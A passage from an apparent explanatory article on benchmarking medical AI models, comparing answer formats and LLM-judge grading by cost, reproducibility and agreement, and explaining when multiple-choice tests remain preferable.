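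| Short free text with a reference answer | Low with a judge | Depends on the judge | Kappa 0.61 between German physicians | Producing a diagnosis or fact unaided |
| Long free text with a rubric | Low with a judge, but rubrics are costly to write | Scores can move by several points with a new judge | Kappa about 0.36 between physicians | Whatever the rubric's writers thought to include |
| Long free text with an expert panel | High, about 62 hours in Zhou's study | Poor, unless the same experts return | 0.53 to 0.84 for doctors' notes, depending on the tool | Potentially everything written, including points nobody anticipated |
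| Ranked diagnoses with probabilities | Low | Exact for the numbers, less so for matching names | Similar to short free text for the names | The differential and how likely each disease is |
| Key-features question | Low, after experts choose the key steps | Exact for menus, otherwise depends on the judge | Similar to short free text for written answers | A few critical steps |
| Script concordance test | Almost none, after a panel sets the key | Same reply, same score | Disagreement among panelists is part of the key | How one finding changes a judgment |

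### Where fixed answers remain the better choice

Free-text answers add little when a question has one settled answer, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy or which of two doses is correct. A model that can answer correctly will usually do so in either format, and using a judge to grade free text introduces more errors.

Fixed answers also suit repeated testing. To check whether an update damaged a model's medical knowledge, a developer needs thousands of questions and a scoring rule that stays the same between tests. Fixed answers are also suitable for a first comparison among dozens of models of very different ability, where multiple-choice and free-text scores correlated at about 0.95 on questions about hospital records.

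Some clinical decisions are already choices from a fixed list, such as the urgency levels that emergency departments assign to patients. A test of triage can reasonably require one of those levels, as long as the scale includes every level a doctor would use. The test of ChatGPT Health had no level for "today", and a better grader could not have made up for the missing level.

When answers are longer than a few words, physicians need to check at least a sample of the judge's grades. In the German study, a sample of 200 questions with five answers each was enough to show that Gemini 3 Flash was a much better judge than Gemma 3 4B. A team that can't afford such a check, or whose only judge belongs to the same family as one of the models being compared, will get a more trustworthy ranking from a well-made multiple-choice test.
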